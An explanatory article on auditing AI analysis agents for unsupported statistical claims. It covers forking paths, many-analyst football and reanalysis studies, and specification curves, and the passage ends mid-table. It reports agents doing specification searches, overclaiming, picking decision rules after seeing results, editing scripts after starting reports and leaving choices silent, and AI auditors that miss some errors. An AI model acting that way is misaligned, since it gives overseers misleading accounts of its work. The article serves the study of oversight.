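# Auditing AI-generated data analyses for unsupported inferential claims

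## What makes an inferential claim unsupported

An inferential claim is a statement that goes beyond the data to say that an effect exists, has a certain size or is causal. The data may support it well, badly or not at all. Data analysis usually ends in such a claim, as when researchers use a poll of 1,000 voters to describe an electorate or the records of one trial to assess a drug. AI systems called analysis agents now carry out these analyses from start to finish, writing and running code on a dataset and reporting a conclusion without step-by-step human direction. Social scientists most often report using Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The overseer is the person, institution or other AI system that must decide whether to rely on the agent's conclusion.

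How common this way of working is depends on what one counts. The most specific figures come from Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026), which surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in February and March 2026. It found that 81% had used generative AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The share using agents that often was 39% among economists, 25% among political scientists and 6% in public health. The sample probably leans towards enthusiasts, because Anthropic recruited respondents for a study that offered them access to its own product. But the survey may also understate current use, because it counted only regular users of command-line tools and the market has grown a great deal since. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, cite an estimate that annualised spending on AI coding applications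 reached $34 billion by September 2026, up from about $4.4 billion in 2025, though much of that spending is for ordinary software work.

Broader surveys give higher numbers because they count any use of AI. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found that nearly half of the 600-odd scientists they surveyed use some form of AI every day. In the *2026 AI Survey* (2026) by APPAM, an association of policy researchers, 84% of 322 respondents had used a general-purpose assistant for research or policy analysis in the past year, and 91% wanted clearer standards for disclosing such use. How much checking scientists do is less clear. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, found that 1,819 academic scientists followed up on ChatGPT's output after about a third of their requests. The other two-thirds must include both output that scientists checked elsewhere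 and output that nobody checked.

### One dataset and one question

Suppose a school district has records for 200 pupils. Half attended an after-school reading club, and all took the same reading test in June, marked out of 100. The district asks an analysis agent whether the club improves reading. Club members averaged 64 and the others 61, with a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) of 10 in each group.

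The difference of 3 points is the estimate. The estimand is the exact quantity it is meant to approximate, perhaps the average effect of attending the club on the score of a pupil in this district. *What Is Your Estimand?*, an article on quantitative methods, urges researchers to define that quantity without reference to any statistical model. The definition matters because "improves reading" could refer to the effect of being offered a place, the effect of attending every week or the effect on weak readers. These effects may have different true values, so two analysts who estimate different ones can disagree without either having made an error.

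With groups of this size, chance alone would typically move the difference by about 1.4 points from one sample to the next. A difference of 3 points is a little over twice that, which gives a p-value of about 0.035. A p-value is the probability, under a specified statistical model, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Here the model assumes that the club makes no difference and that the groups are otherwise alike. Under that model, a gap of 3 points or more in either direction would appear in about 3.5% of such samples. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less. The American Statistical Association's guidance, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), warns that the p-value is neither the probability that a hypothesis is true nor the probability that chance alone produced the data. The mistake is easy to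 make. In *I didn't say that! Part 2*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2014) reports that the magazine *American Scientist* edited an article he had co-written on such problems so that its second sentence defined the p-value as the probability that a result was really random.

To get from 200 records to a difference of 3 points, the agent had to settle a number of smaller matters. Each is a fork, a point where two or more options are open and the analyst must take one:

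- count every registered pupil as a member, or only those who came to at least half the sessions;
- keep or drop pupils who changed school during the year;
- use the whole test score, or only the comprehension part;
- adjust for last year's score, or leave it out;
- keep or discard near-zero scores from pupils who walked out of the test.

A specification is a complete set of the choices needed to turn the dataset into an estimate. Five two-way choices give 2⁵ = 32 specifications. A specification is defensible if competent reviewers would accept it as a valid way to answer the question. Many of the 32 probably are, but those that leave out last year's score are doubtful, because keen readers may be more likely to join reading clubs.

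### Four failures

An inferential claim about the reading club can go wrong at four points, and an overseer needs different evidence to catch each one.

The simplest failure is reporting a result that the code did not produce. For example, the agent may write 3.4 where its script printed 3.0, or describe a robustness check it never ran. Anyone with the code and data can catch this without making any statistical judgments, by running the script and comparing its output with the report.

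In an invalid analysis, the reported number matches the code's output but can't be used to answer the question. If club members already read better in September, the raw gap in June is partly due to who joins. If the 200 pupils come from eight classrooms, a test that treats them as 200 independent cases may overstate the precision of the estimate. Reviewers need to know both the method and the subject to spot such faults, and competent reviewers will disagree about borderline cases.

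A claim can also be unsupported because of a result-dependent choice, where the agent settled on a specification or a decision rule after seeing what result it would give. A decision rule turns a set of estimates into the verdict "supported" or "not supported". If 20 of the 32 specifications show a significant benefit, the data support the club under the rule "most specifications must agree" but not under "all must agree", so an agent that picks its rule after counting can choose the verdict. This can happen even when the code is correct and every option is defensible. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, point out that ordinary methodological review judges whether an analysis is valid given the choices made, and often cannot tell whether the analyst selected those choices from many alternatives because of their result. A clean report is therefore weak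 evidence that the choices did not depend on the result.

Wording is overstated when it claims more than the estimate supports, even if the calculation is correct. "The club raises reading scores" asserts causation, and "reading clubs work" extends one district's result to everywhere. "The data prove" claims a certainty that a p-value of 0.035 doesn't provide. The same estimate would support "members scored 3 points higher on average". Overstated wording is easy to confuse with a result-dependent decision rule, because a verdict is also expressed in words. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) helps to separate the two by treating the production of estimates and their interpretation as distinct layers, and notes that a prompt can target either one. The choice of rule was result-dependent if the verdict changed because the agent switched rules after seeing the estimates, whereas the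 wording is at fault if the agent kept the same rule but claimed more than it supported.

### Researcher degrees of freedom

Of the four, the result-dependent choice has the largest literature, because its damage does not show in any single analysis. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the decisions about data collection, exclusions, comparisons and control variables that researchers rarely make in advance. In roughly 30 psychology articles, they found that the cut-off for a "too slow" reaction time ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 milliseconds. None of these cut-offs is necessarily wrong, so a researcher can justify any of them. They then used the same kind of freedom to produce an absurd finding from a real experiment on 20 students. After they adjusted for fathers' ages, students who had listened to the Beatles'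 "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than students who had heard another song (p = 0.040).

P-hacking is trying several analyses and reporting one because its result is significant. If no effect exists, a single test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive rises to about 40% with ten independent tests (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and to 81% with 32.

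The 32 specifications of the reading-club data are far from independent, though. They use mostly the same pupils and the same scores, so when chance pushes one estimate up it tends to push the others up too. In the extreme case of ten identical tests, the chance of a false positive is still 5%. Whatever the dependence between them, the rate for ten tests lies somewhere between 5% and 50%, and finding out where takes a simulation. Simmons and colleagues ran one, with 15,000 samples of random numbers for each scenario:

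| Freedom that the researcher uses | Chance of a false positive at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Two outcomes, correlated at 0.5, tested separately and as an average | 9.5% |
| Ten more observations per group if the first test finds nothing | 7.7% |
| Controlling for gender, or for its interaction with the treatment, or not | 11.7% |
| Dropping, or keeping, one of three experimental conditions | 12.6% |
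| All four together | 60.7% |

The first row involves three tests. If they had been independent, the rate would have been 14.3% instead of 9.5%, so correlation reduced the problem but did not remove it. Correlation also makes agreement between analyses less convincing, since 30 correlated specifications that point the same way are much weaker evidence than 30 independent confirmations.

### The garden of forking paths

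All of this supposes that somebody runs several tests and picks one. The article that *American Scientist* later edited makes a less intuitive claim. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that one test, run once and honestly reported, can be biased in the same way. Write *y* for the data, *T* for the test and φ for the analyst's choices about coding, exclusions, controls and comparisons. They distinguish four procedures:

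- a single fixed test, T(y), where no choices were open;
- a prechosen test, T(y; φ), where the analyst fixed φ before seeing the data;
- a data-dependent test, T(y; φ(y)), where the analyst ran one test but would have run another had the data looked different;
- fishing, where the analyst ran many tests and reported the best.

Researchers accused of fishing for significant results deny it, and take that to mean that they chose their test in advance. Gelman and Loken think that most of them ran a test whose choice depended on the data.

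Suppose the agent in the reading club example first plots the scores for boys and girls. It sees a wider gap between members and non-members among the girls, so it tests only the girls and reports one p-value. Had the gap been wider among the boys, it would have tested them instead, with an equally sensible story about why boys benefit. Suppose also that the club has no effect and that the two groups are equal in size and spread. Because the agent always tests the group with the larger gap, in either direction, it finds a significant result whenever either group would have given one. The false-positive rate is therefore 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, almost double the stated 5%, even though the agent ran only one test. Gunsilius and colleagues make the same argument with an agent that looks at teenagers and adults before deciding whose employment to test after a rise in the minimum wage. The p-value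 would be valid if the agent had chosen the group before seeing the data, but it may not be when the agent uses the same data to choose the analysis and to run the test.

Forking paths also arise in data preparation. Gelman and Loken discuss a study of men's arm circumference and their views on redistribution. The key result for American subjects was not significant on the scale used for Danish subjects, but it became significant after the researchers removed two items that correlated poorly with the rest. The removal may have been reasonable, but it depended on the data. *Forking paths come from choices in data processing and also from choices* (2018), a post on Gelman's blog, treats such decisions as no different from the choice of a statistical model, and rejects "I only did one comparison" as a defence.

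An inferential claim can be unsupported even when the hypothesis was stated in advance, because one scientific hypothesis corresponds to many statistical ones. The psychologist Daryl Bem reported that students could foresee the position of erotic pictures, and he told critics that he had this hypothesis before he had the data. Gelman and Loken accept that account. But a difference between men and women would also have fitted his theory, and so would a significantly *worse* score on erotic pictures, which could be interpreted as disturbed precognition. Bem's prediction therefore did not determine which statistical hypothesis he would test.

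Gelman and Loken argue that anyone who uses a p-value must accept questions about what would have happened with other data, because a p-value is already a statement about data that never occurred. This is their answer to the obvious complaint that faulting researchers for analyses they never ran is unfair, and they grant that it sounds odd. They also say that multiplicity does little harm where real effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. Their argument is weaker on evidence, because what a human analyst would have done with other data is nearly always conjecture.

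### What an analysis agent leaves behind

An agent's run can leave four kinds of record. The report gives the conclusion and some account of the method. The code gives the computation that produced the final numbers. The execution log contains everything the agent ran, saw and discarded. The stated reasoning is what the agent wrote to explain its choices. Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to disclose every analysis they conducted and how they selected the ones they reported. A complete log lets an overseer check that disclosure.

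An analysis's code and its written account do not always match. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026) call a choice that appears in the code but not in the accompanying text a silent decision. Their system, *ForkSCOPE*, extracts analytic choices from code and compares them with the text. Even when a log exists, readers may not be able to find the decisions in it. Researchers who described their work with agents for *Atlas* (2026) complained that agents made consequential choices without telling them, and one had watched an agent drop promising hypotheses with no visible reasoning. All of them said they delegated more when they could see that the agent's decisions served their question.

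In a November 2026 paper, Gunsilius and colleagues used logs to classify the steps in 2,944 runs in which OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna analyzed data from a well-known minimum-wage study. In the first tenth of the run, 94% of the agents had inspected the data. Before writing a script, 97.9% ran some analysis, and about 23.5% changed the script containing their final analysis after they had begun the report. The logs directly record data-dependent tests in Gelman and Loken's sense, although the prompt asked for the most statistically compelling finding, and a neutral request might produce less of this behavior.

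Even a perfect log omits part of the deliberation when the agent uses an OpenAI model, because these models return only summaries of their internal reasoning. Correcting for the number of tests in the log is not enough either, because the right count includes analyses the agent would have run on other data. When the stronger GPT-6.1-Sol counted its own tests on different subsamples of the minimum-wage data, the total ranged from 6 to 194.

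An agent differs from a human analyst in two ways. First, it can search through many analyses quickly and at little cost. In experiments that Miao and colleagues published in July 2026, Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6 fitted 100 candidate models per run and then chose one to report. A run took roughly 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. A search on that scale would once have taken a research assistant days, and the effort discouraged such searches. Second, an overseer can reset an agent and run it again with the same prompt on altered data, provided that the same model version is still available, whereas a person cannot unsee a dataset. The overseer can therefore measure what the agent would have done had the data differed, and can use that measurement to correct the p-value.

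Audits of AI agents borrow four methods that researchers developed to check each other's work. In a many-analyst study, independent analysts test the same hypothesis on the same data to show how much their answers vary. A multiverse analysis runs every combination of defensible analysis choices and reports all the results. A specification curve plots the estimates from many specifications in order of size, shows the choices behind each, and tests the set jointly. Preregistration creates a time-stamped record of the hypothesis and analysis plan before anyone can see the results. These methods address analysis choices that depend on the results, but they don't check whether a reported number came from the code.

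## Football referees and red cards: many analysts, human and AI

The best-known many-analyst study is *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018). In it, 29 teams of researchers used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with dark skin than to players with light skin. A red card sends a player off for the rest of the match. Before showing one, referees often have to guess whether a foul was deliberate, and prejudice could influence the guess.

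The file covers 2,053 players from the top men's divisions of England, France, Germany and Spain in the 2012–13 season, and the 3,147 referees they had met over their careers. Each of its 146,028 rows pairs one player with one referee and gives the number of matches they shared and how many red cards the player received from that referee. Two people who did not know the research question rated the players' skin tone from photographs, on a five-point scale from very light to very dark.

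The teams still had a lot to decide. More than 450 players had no photograph. Defenders may collect more red cards than forwards whatever their skin tone, so position was an obvious variable to adjust for. Club and league were less obvious, because the file listed each player's club and league at the time of data collection, and many players had moved since receiving their cards.

Each team first worked alone. The teams then read descriptions of one another's methods, with the results removed, and could revise their own analyses in response to comments. The project took 20 months and involved 61 analysts, 38 of whom had a doctorate.

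To compare the results, the organisers expressed each one as an odds ratio, which is the odds of a red card for players with very dark skin divided by the odds for players with very light skin. The odds are the probability of getting a red card divided by the probability of not getting one. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The 29 ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31, which means 31% higher odds for the darkest-skinned players. Twenty teams found a significant positive effect, and the other nine found no significant effect in either direction.

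Of the 29 estimates, 24 lie between 1.02 and 1.48, so the full range exaggerates the disagreement about size. The team with the highest estimate had a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the values that its model and data do not rule out) from 0.11 to 78.66, so it was among the nine without a significant result. The disagreement about significance is harder to dismiss, because two teams with the same estimate, 1.28, reached different conclusions. One used logistic regression with three control variables and got an interval from 1.04 to 1.57, which excludes 1, so its result was significant. The other used a linear model with six control variables and got an interval from 0.77 to 2.13, which includes 1.

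Intervals depend heavily on how an analyst treats repeated observations. A player's skin tone is the same in every row where he appears, so 146,028 rows contain much less information about skin tone than 146,028 separate players would. An analyst can account for this by clustering the standard errors, which measure how far an estimate would typically move from one sample to another. Clustering recalculates them on the assumption that rows sharing a player or referee are related. An alternative is to include differences between players or referees in the model itself, but five teams used neither method.

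| Treatment of repeated players and referees | Teams | Significant effect | Median odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between players, referees or both built into the model | 15 | 12 | 1.32 |
| Clustered standard errors | 8 | 4 | 1.28 |
| No allowance | 5 | 4 | 1.39 |
| Fixed effects for referees only | 1 | 0 | 0.89 |

The groups are small and the teams differed in many other ways. They used 21 combinations of control variables. Apart from the number of games, only player position appeared in more than half of the analyses.

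Silberzahn and colleagues found little about the analysts themselves that explained why their results differed. Team leaders' beliefs before they saw the data correlated only weakly with the results they later reported (0.14, not significant). Teams with more statistical expertise were somewhat more likely to find a significant effect (78% against 68%), but their estimates varied just as much. Analyses that other teams rated highly had a median odds ratio of 1.31, compared with 1.28 for those rated lower. In a later round, specialists in each technique checked the analyses for seven specific statistical problems, and their ratings were also unrelated to the results.

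This last finding is awkward for an overseer, because knowledgeable reviewers who knew the data well could not have used their quality ratings to predict which analyses would give high or low estimates. The spread does not show that anyone was p-hacking, since the teams knew their work would be public and had little to gain from significant results. Preregistration would not have removed the spread either, because 29 teams could have registered 29 different plans. The study measured how much room an analyst would have to reach a particular answer if they wanted one. Economists call the spread caused by such differences between analysts the nonstandard error.

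### Four questions in one

Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl, two sociologists in Munich, objected in 2021 that the teams disagreed largely because they were answering different questions. "Are players with dark skin more likely to receive red cards?" sounds precise, but from the teams' reports they identified at least four readings of it:

- what the plain difference in red-card rates is, with no adjustment;
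- whether referees discriminate, meaning that skin tone matters after adjustment for things like position;
- which variables best predict red cards, and whether skin tone is among them;
- whether an unorthodox method can turn up something new, given that other teams would cover the standard ones.

Only the first two readings have a clear estimand, and their true values can differ. Adjusting for position is correct under the second reading but wrong under the first.

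Many reports never stated a question, so Auspurg and Brüderl could not simply sort the teams by question and check whether the results converged within each group. Instead, they fixed the estimand as discrimination and ran a multiverse analysis. Their adjustments could include variables that might link skin tone to red cards without discrimination, such as position or body weight. They left out goals scored because a player who has been sent off has less time to score. Age, height, weight and position could each enter in three ways. The models could also include club, country or neither, and victories per game could be in or out. That makes 3⁵ × 2 = 486 specifications.

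The AI analyses had a median odds ratio of 1.28, close to the human teams' 1.31, but their standard deviation was only 0.06, compared with 0.45 for the human teams. Every AI estimate was above 1. Including the player's club made the most difference, lowering the odds ratio by 0.12 on average.

This is good evidence that a vague question inflated the spread, though the comparison somewhat overstates the improvement. The two outlying teams account for much of the 0.45. All 486 specifications also used logistic regression with clustered standard errors, two choices on which the human teams had differed. A separate check with linear models gave the same general pattern. The fairest comparison may be with the ten human teams that Auspurg and Brüderl were confident had studied discrimination. Their results had a standard deviation of 0.10.

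Fixing the estimand reduced disagreement about significance much less than it reduced differences between the estimates. Of the 486 specifications, 68% gave a significant effect, almost exactly the share of human teams that found one. An agent that reported only one of them could still choose whether to report a significant effect, even though all the specifications gave similar estimates.

Auspurg and Brüderl also doubted the answer their specifications agreed on, partly because the data lack variables such as the exact minutes each player spent on the pitch. They calculated that an unmeasured factor correlated at only 0.1 with skin tone and about 0.05 with red cards would be enough to make the effect non-significant, and they thought such factors likely. Running more specifications cannot fix this problem, because they all lack the same variables. Players with darker skin also received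 fewer yellow cards, which fits poorly with simple referee bias.

### A hundred published studies

A single football dataset might be unusually open to interpretation, and organisers of many-analyst studies may prefer such datasets. Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, avoided this problem by drawing a stratified random sample of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018. From each study, their team selected one claim that rested on a single statistical test. At least five analysts then received the article and its data, and each tested the claim as they thought best. In total, 457 analysts did 504 reanalyses.

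They compared effect sizes with Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. The reading-club gap of 3 points, with a standard deviation of 10, gives a d of 0.3.

| Measure of agreement with the original study | Result |
|---|---|
| Reanalyses with an effect size within 0.05 of the original | 34% |
| Reanalyses with an effect size within 0.20 of the original | 57% |
| Reanalyses that reached the same conclusion | 74% |
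| Reanalyses that found no effect or were inconclusive | 24% |
| Reanalyses that found the opposite effect | 2% |
| Claims that every reanalyst upheld | 34% |
| Claims that more than half of the reanalysts upheld | 80% |

A reader can usually rely on a single published analysis for the direction of an effect, but often not for its size. Although 74% of reanalyses agreed with the original, all the reanalysts agreed with it on only 34% of claims, mostly because unanimous agreement is less likely than individual agreement. If each of five reanalysts had an independent 74% chance of agreeing with the original, all five would agree on only 22% of claims. The actual figure is higher, so disagreement was concentrated in some of the studies. *Same Data, Different Results* (2026), a press summary from the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, which employs one of the co-authors,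 described the reanalysts' conclusions as "completely different from those of the original researchers", an overstatement of the kind an audit should catch.

All reanalysts agreed with the original conclusion for nearly half of the experiments but less than a third of the observational studies, probably because an experiment leaves fewer variables to choose from. Agreement was not visibly higher for studies with large samples. As in the football study, neither self-rated expertise nor peer ratings of quality explained the disagreement.

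The reanalyses also tended to find smaller effects, with a mean d of 0.49 compared with 0.73 in the originals. Aczel and colleagues note that the original authors may have favoured large effects, the reanalysts small ones, or both. The reanalysts had read the original article, which could have made their choices more similar to the original ones, but they also had a reason to find something new. The sample excluded studies whose data were unavailable or whose results the organisers had tried and failed to reproduce, so it probably makes the literature as a whole look more reliable than it is.

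Five analysts per study are also too few to show the range of defensible answers, and recruiting even that many for 100 studies took a lot of work. With AI agents, recruitment no longer limits the number of analyses.

### AI agents in place of the teams

In a July 2026 paper, Martin Bertran, Riccardo Fogliato and Zhiwei Steven Wu repeated the many-analyst design with AI agents, in 4,946 runs. Each agent worked alone on a fixed dataset and hypothesis and reported an estimate, a confidence interval, a p-value and a verdict of "supported" or "not supported".

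They used three datasets. The first was the football data. The second came from a randomised trial in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested whether AI tools help experienced open-source programmers. The third was the American National Election Studies, a series of voter surveys that began in 1948. The agents used it to test a hypothesis about political views.

Bertran and colleagues specified the estimand for each dataset in advance, as Auspurg and Brüderl had recommended. For football, it was the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card by skin tone. For the programming trial, it was the ratio of typical times to finish a first version with and without AI. The agents had to decide the rest, including how to handle missing values, which controls to use, what type of model to fit and how to calculate standard errors.

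The study ran four models, all from 2025. One was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the paper also cites technical documentation for Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The rates below are for that generation of models, and newer ones may behave differently.

Each agent also received one of five personas, which were short instructions that set its attitude. The standard persona asked for rigour and transparency. A sceptical persona added that the hypothesis was probably false, and an enthusiastic one added that it was probably true. The other two encouraged the agent to search for analyses that favoured the hypothesis, one more forcefully than the other.

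The agents' results varied widely on all three datasets, as the human teams' results had. Bertran and colleagues traced the differences to choices in data preparation, modelling and inference, and the mix of choices varied with the AI model and the persona.

Belief alone had little influence on the p-values. In the football and programming data, the sceptical and enthusiastic personas produced almost the same p-values as the standard one, while the two search personas produced clearly lower ones. In the election data, p-values varied widely under every persona, and the personas differed less from one another. Prior views also hardly predicted the results of the human teams that analysed the football data. The weak effect of belief suggests that a user who merely tells an agent that a hypothesis is plausible does less damage than one who asks for supporting evidence. Miao and colleagues also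 tried personas, on the immigration data from a many-analyst study by Breznau and colleagues.

### An auditor that reads the whole transcript

Some of the agents' analyses were bad, and a spread made up of bad analyses would be little evidence of how much defensible ones differ. Bertran and colleagues therefore had a second AI system, the auditor, review every run. They told it to act as a critical journal reviewer and gave it the final report and the full transcript, including all the code the agent ran and its output, so it could check the report against what the agent had done.

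The auditor scored each run from 0 to 10 on 12 dimensions and gave an overall verdict on a four-step scale from compliant to noncompliant. Its dimensions address three of the four ways in which a claim can fail:

- **Results the code did not produce.** An analysis whose claimed results the auditor could not find in the transcript scored zero on everything.
- **Invalid analysis.** Several dimensions ask whether the agent estimated the specified quantity, respected the structure of the data and used a suitable method.
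- **Overstated wording.** "Conclusion discipline" asks whether the size and uncertainty of the estimate justify the verdict.

The prompt has no dimension specifically for result-dependent choice. The closest is robustness, which covers whether the agent tried alternatives and whether the finding held under them. But the auditor could often see a search in the transcript, and it mentioned specification search much more often in its comments on runs it marked as failing.

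The auditor failed runs most often under the two search personas, whose agents ran specification searches and overclaimed far more often than the others. Removing the failed runs substantially lowered the share of "supported" verdicts under the search personas, most of all in the programming trial, but hardly changed it under the sceptical, standard and enthusiastic personas.

Among the runs that passed the audit, support rates still differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the extreme personas. An overseer who received one of these reports with the auditor's approval would have a competent analysis, but its conclusion would depend heavily on an instruction that the report does not have to mention.

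An agent that picks defensible specifications for the results they produce can still pass an audit, as it could pass other methodological review. The selection shows up when many runs are compared, but an auditor that sees one transcript at a time cannot make that comparison. Bertran and colleagues therefore want researchers to publish the exact prompt alongside the code and data, and to report a range of specifications with any AI-generated analysis.

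The auditor also made mistakes. In fewer than 1% of runs the agent got the direction wrong, for example by declaring a hypothesis supported when the effect pointed the other way. The auditor did not reliably notice these errors, and Bertran and colleagues corrected the verdicts with a simple rule that compared the sign of the estimate with the prediction, which worked better here than the AI auditor. It is harder to say how often the auditor wrongly passed or failed an analysis on subtler grounds, and they leave the evaluation of such auditors as an open problem.

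They also gave AI analysts one human team's written specification for the football analysis and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The new estimates clustered around the team's original one, so the choices the team had left unstated made little difference. An overseer could test an agent's report in the same way, by giving the described method to fresh agents and checking how much their results vary. Wide variation would mean that the description is missing something important.

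### Decisions missing from the report

In September 2026, Balaji and colleagues looked directly for those missing choices using ForkSCOPE, their system for comparing code with prose. They applied it to 204 football analyses from the same collection, all by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and covering all five personas. They also included the scripts of 19 human teams from the original project.

ForkSCOPE uses Claude models to read each analysis. It first assigns every line of the script either to an analytic decision or to a category such as loading files or drawing plots. It then divides the report into claims and links each decision in the code to any claim that refers to it. A decision with no linked claim is called silent. For example, if a script drops every player without a skin-tone rating and the report doesn't mention missing ratings, the system counts one silent decision. It also records cases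 where the report's description of a decision doesn't match the code.

ForkSCOPE must next recognise the same decision in different scripts. It merges two actions into one option if swapping them would not change what the analysis did. It places two options at the same fork if one competent analyst could not do both in a single script. The system does not use a predefined list of forks, because such lists leave out some decisions. Bertran and colleagues had sorted their agents' football decisions into 21 predefined slots, and a third of the 1,120 items did not fit any of them.

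The 223 analyses contained 3,946 decisions, or nearly 18 each, which ForkSCOPE organised into 317 forks. Most of the forks were rare. Only 17 were both common and contested, meaning that at least a quarter of the analyses reached them and those analyses split between options.

Between 7% and 9% of decisions were silent, or one or two per analysis. But a report can mention a decision without describing it well enough for anyone to reconstruct it. Balaji and colleagues could recover about 64% of the decision trail from the prose alone in AI reports and 53% in human ones. When a report mentioned a decision, its description matched the code 92% of the time for AI and 85% for humans.

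The agents documented their work somewhat better than the human teams did on this measure, but the comparison is rough because the human sample is small and ForkSCOPE recovered the human teams' decisions less reliably. For an overseer, it matters more that even the agents' reports left out over a third of the analysis decisions, so reading a report can't replace reading the code.

The silent share is uncertain. It roughly doubled when Balaji and colleagues used Claude Sonnet instead of Claude Opus as the reader, and they have not established which model's reading is closer to the truth. The map of forks is more stable. Two maps built from scratch agreed on all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached, though the rare forks varied. The work cost $804, or about $3.60 per analysis. ForkSCOPE may miss analyses that the agent ran and then deleted, because it works from the final script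 and the report. Bertran's auditor has the full transcript, so it is better able to find them.

ForkSCOPE can also estimate which forks mattered. Balaji and colleagues fitted a model that predicts each agent's verdict from the options it chose, and then divided the credit among the forks using Shapley values, a method from game theory for splitting a joint result between contributors. The way the agent estimated its standard errors came first by a wide margin:

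| Fork | Contribution to the verdict |
|---|---|
| How to estimate the standard errors | 0.115 |
| Which combination of regression model, estimator and standard errors to use | 0.041 |
| How to handle missing skin-tone ratings | 0.040 |
| Whether to enter skin tone as a continuous scale or split it into groups | 0.037 |
| Which rule decides that the effect is "supported" | 0.028 |

Only the first three of these were statistically distinguishable from zero. The human teams' results had also differed by their choice of standard errors. Half of the teams that clustered them found a significant effect, compared with four-fifths of those that made no allowance for clustering. This choice usually changes the width of the interval around the estimated effect but not the estimate itself, which can reverse a verdict when the interval's lower end is close to "no difference". Accordingly, the agents'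 choices predicted their verdicts much better than they predicted their estimates. In analyses that the model had not seen, the choices accounted for about 29% of the variation in verdicts and 8% of the variation in the (log) odds ratio.

These scores do not prove that changing the standard errors alone would have changed the verdicts. The agents were not randomly assigned these options, so those that chose one type of standard error may have differed in other ways. Their personas are one likely difference, since an agent looking for support had a reason to choose both a narrow interval and a favourable verdict.

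## Hurricane names and screen time: one claim against its alternatives

A multiverse analysis includes pairs of specifications that differ in only one choice, so it can isolate that choice's effect, which ForkSCOPE could not do. An auditor can run one without a second team of analysts, using only the data and one claim.

In a well-known 2014 paper in *PNAS*, Kiju Jung and three colleagues reported that hurricanes with female names kill more people than hurricanes with male names. They argued that people find a female name less threatening and so take fewer precautions. *PNAS* then published four critical letters, but the critics did not agree with one another. One wanted to add a term that combined a storm's intensity with the damage it did, while another wanted to remove damage from the model altogether. The other two objected to how Jung's team handled the deadliest storms.

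Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) chose the hurricane paper for *Specification Curve* because of this dispute, in which each critic had proposed a different analysis. They ran 1,728 analyses.

### Building the set

A specification enters the set if it fits the theory, is statistically valid and does not duplicate another. Taking the logarithm of deaths plus 1 and the logarithm of deaths plus 1.1, for instance, would count one choice twice. The supplement to the published version, *Specification Curve Analysis* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2020), lists the options and the reasons for them:

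| Fork | Choice by Jung and colleagues | Options in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Which storms to leave out | Katrina and Audrey | 6: none, Katrina, both, or both plus the one, two or three most damaging of the rest |
| How to measure femininity | Rating from 1 to 11 | 2: the rating, or simply male or female |
| Type of regression | Negative binomial, a model for counts | 2: that, or a linear model of the logarithm of deaths |
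| How to enter damage | In dollars | 2: dollars, or their logarithm |
| Where a name should matter | More in destructive, low-pressure storms | 6: that, four variants of it, or an equal effect in every storm |
| Extra controls | None | 3: none, the year, or before and after 1979 |

The first fork is a clear case of a data-dependent choice. Jung and colleagues ran their regressions with Katrina (1,833 deaths) and Audrey (416 deaths) included, then dropped both storms because the model fitted badly. A textbook by one of Jung's co-authors suggests 35 ways of dealing with that kind of misfit.

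The options in the table multiply to 864, which is half the reported total. Simonsohn and colleagues probably crossed the exclusions for deaths (none, one or two storms) with those for damage (none to three) without reporting that decision. That would give twelve options for the first fork and the reported total of 1,728 specifications.

Simonsohn and colleagues also left out some options that they considered sensible. For example, they could have more than doubled the sample by adding tropical storms, which also have names and kill people. They kept to the original list of hurricanes because most papers have no such easy source of extra data. The 1,728 specifications are therefore a large sample of the defensible ones, which nobody can list in full.

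### Reading the curve

The upper panel of a specification curve shows the estimates in order of size. The lower panel has a row for each analytic option, with a mark under every estimate that used it, so a reader can see which choices are common among the smallest and largest estimates. When there are too many specifications to run or plot them all, a random subset is enough.

For hurricanes, the estimates run from about 1 fewer death to 12 more deaths for a storm with a female name. Of the 1,728 estimates, 1,704 are positive, but only 37 are statistically significant. The few negative estimates come only from an odd combination of choices, including a linear model, the logarithm of damage and no control for the year.

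With the curve, readers do not need to decide which of the letters was right, because even if they accept the original selection of storms and treatment of damage, changing almost any other arbitrary choice makes the result non-significant.

### Testing the whole set at once

Counting significant results does not tell an auditor how many to expect if names have no effect. The count of positive estimates is just as hard to interpret, because the specifications use nearly the same storms and their estimates tend to move together. No simple formula accounts for this overlap, so Simonsohn and colleagues used a simulation:

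1. Shuffle the names among the storms. Deaths, damage and dates stay as they were, and any remaining link between names and deaths is accidental.
2. Run all 1,728 specifications on the shuffled data and reduce the curve to one number, such as the median estimate.
3. Repeat this 500 times.
4. Calculate the share of shuffled datasets whose number is at least as extreme as the real one. This share, with exact ties counted as half, is the joint p-value.

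In 425 of the 500 shuffled datasets, at least 37 specifications were significant, so the joint p-value for the number of significant results is 0.85. The 37 specifications that support the claim are no more than chance would usually produce.

The same paper applies the test to a field experiment on hiring, in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented CVs. They gave some applicants distinctively Black names and varied the quality of the CVs.

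| Claim | Median effect | Estimates with the predicted sign | Those also significant |
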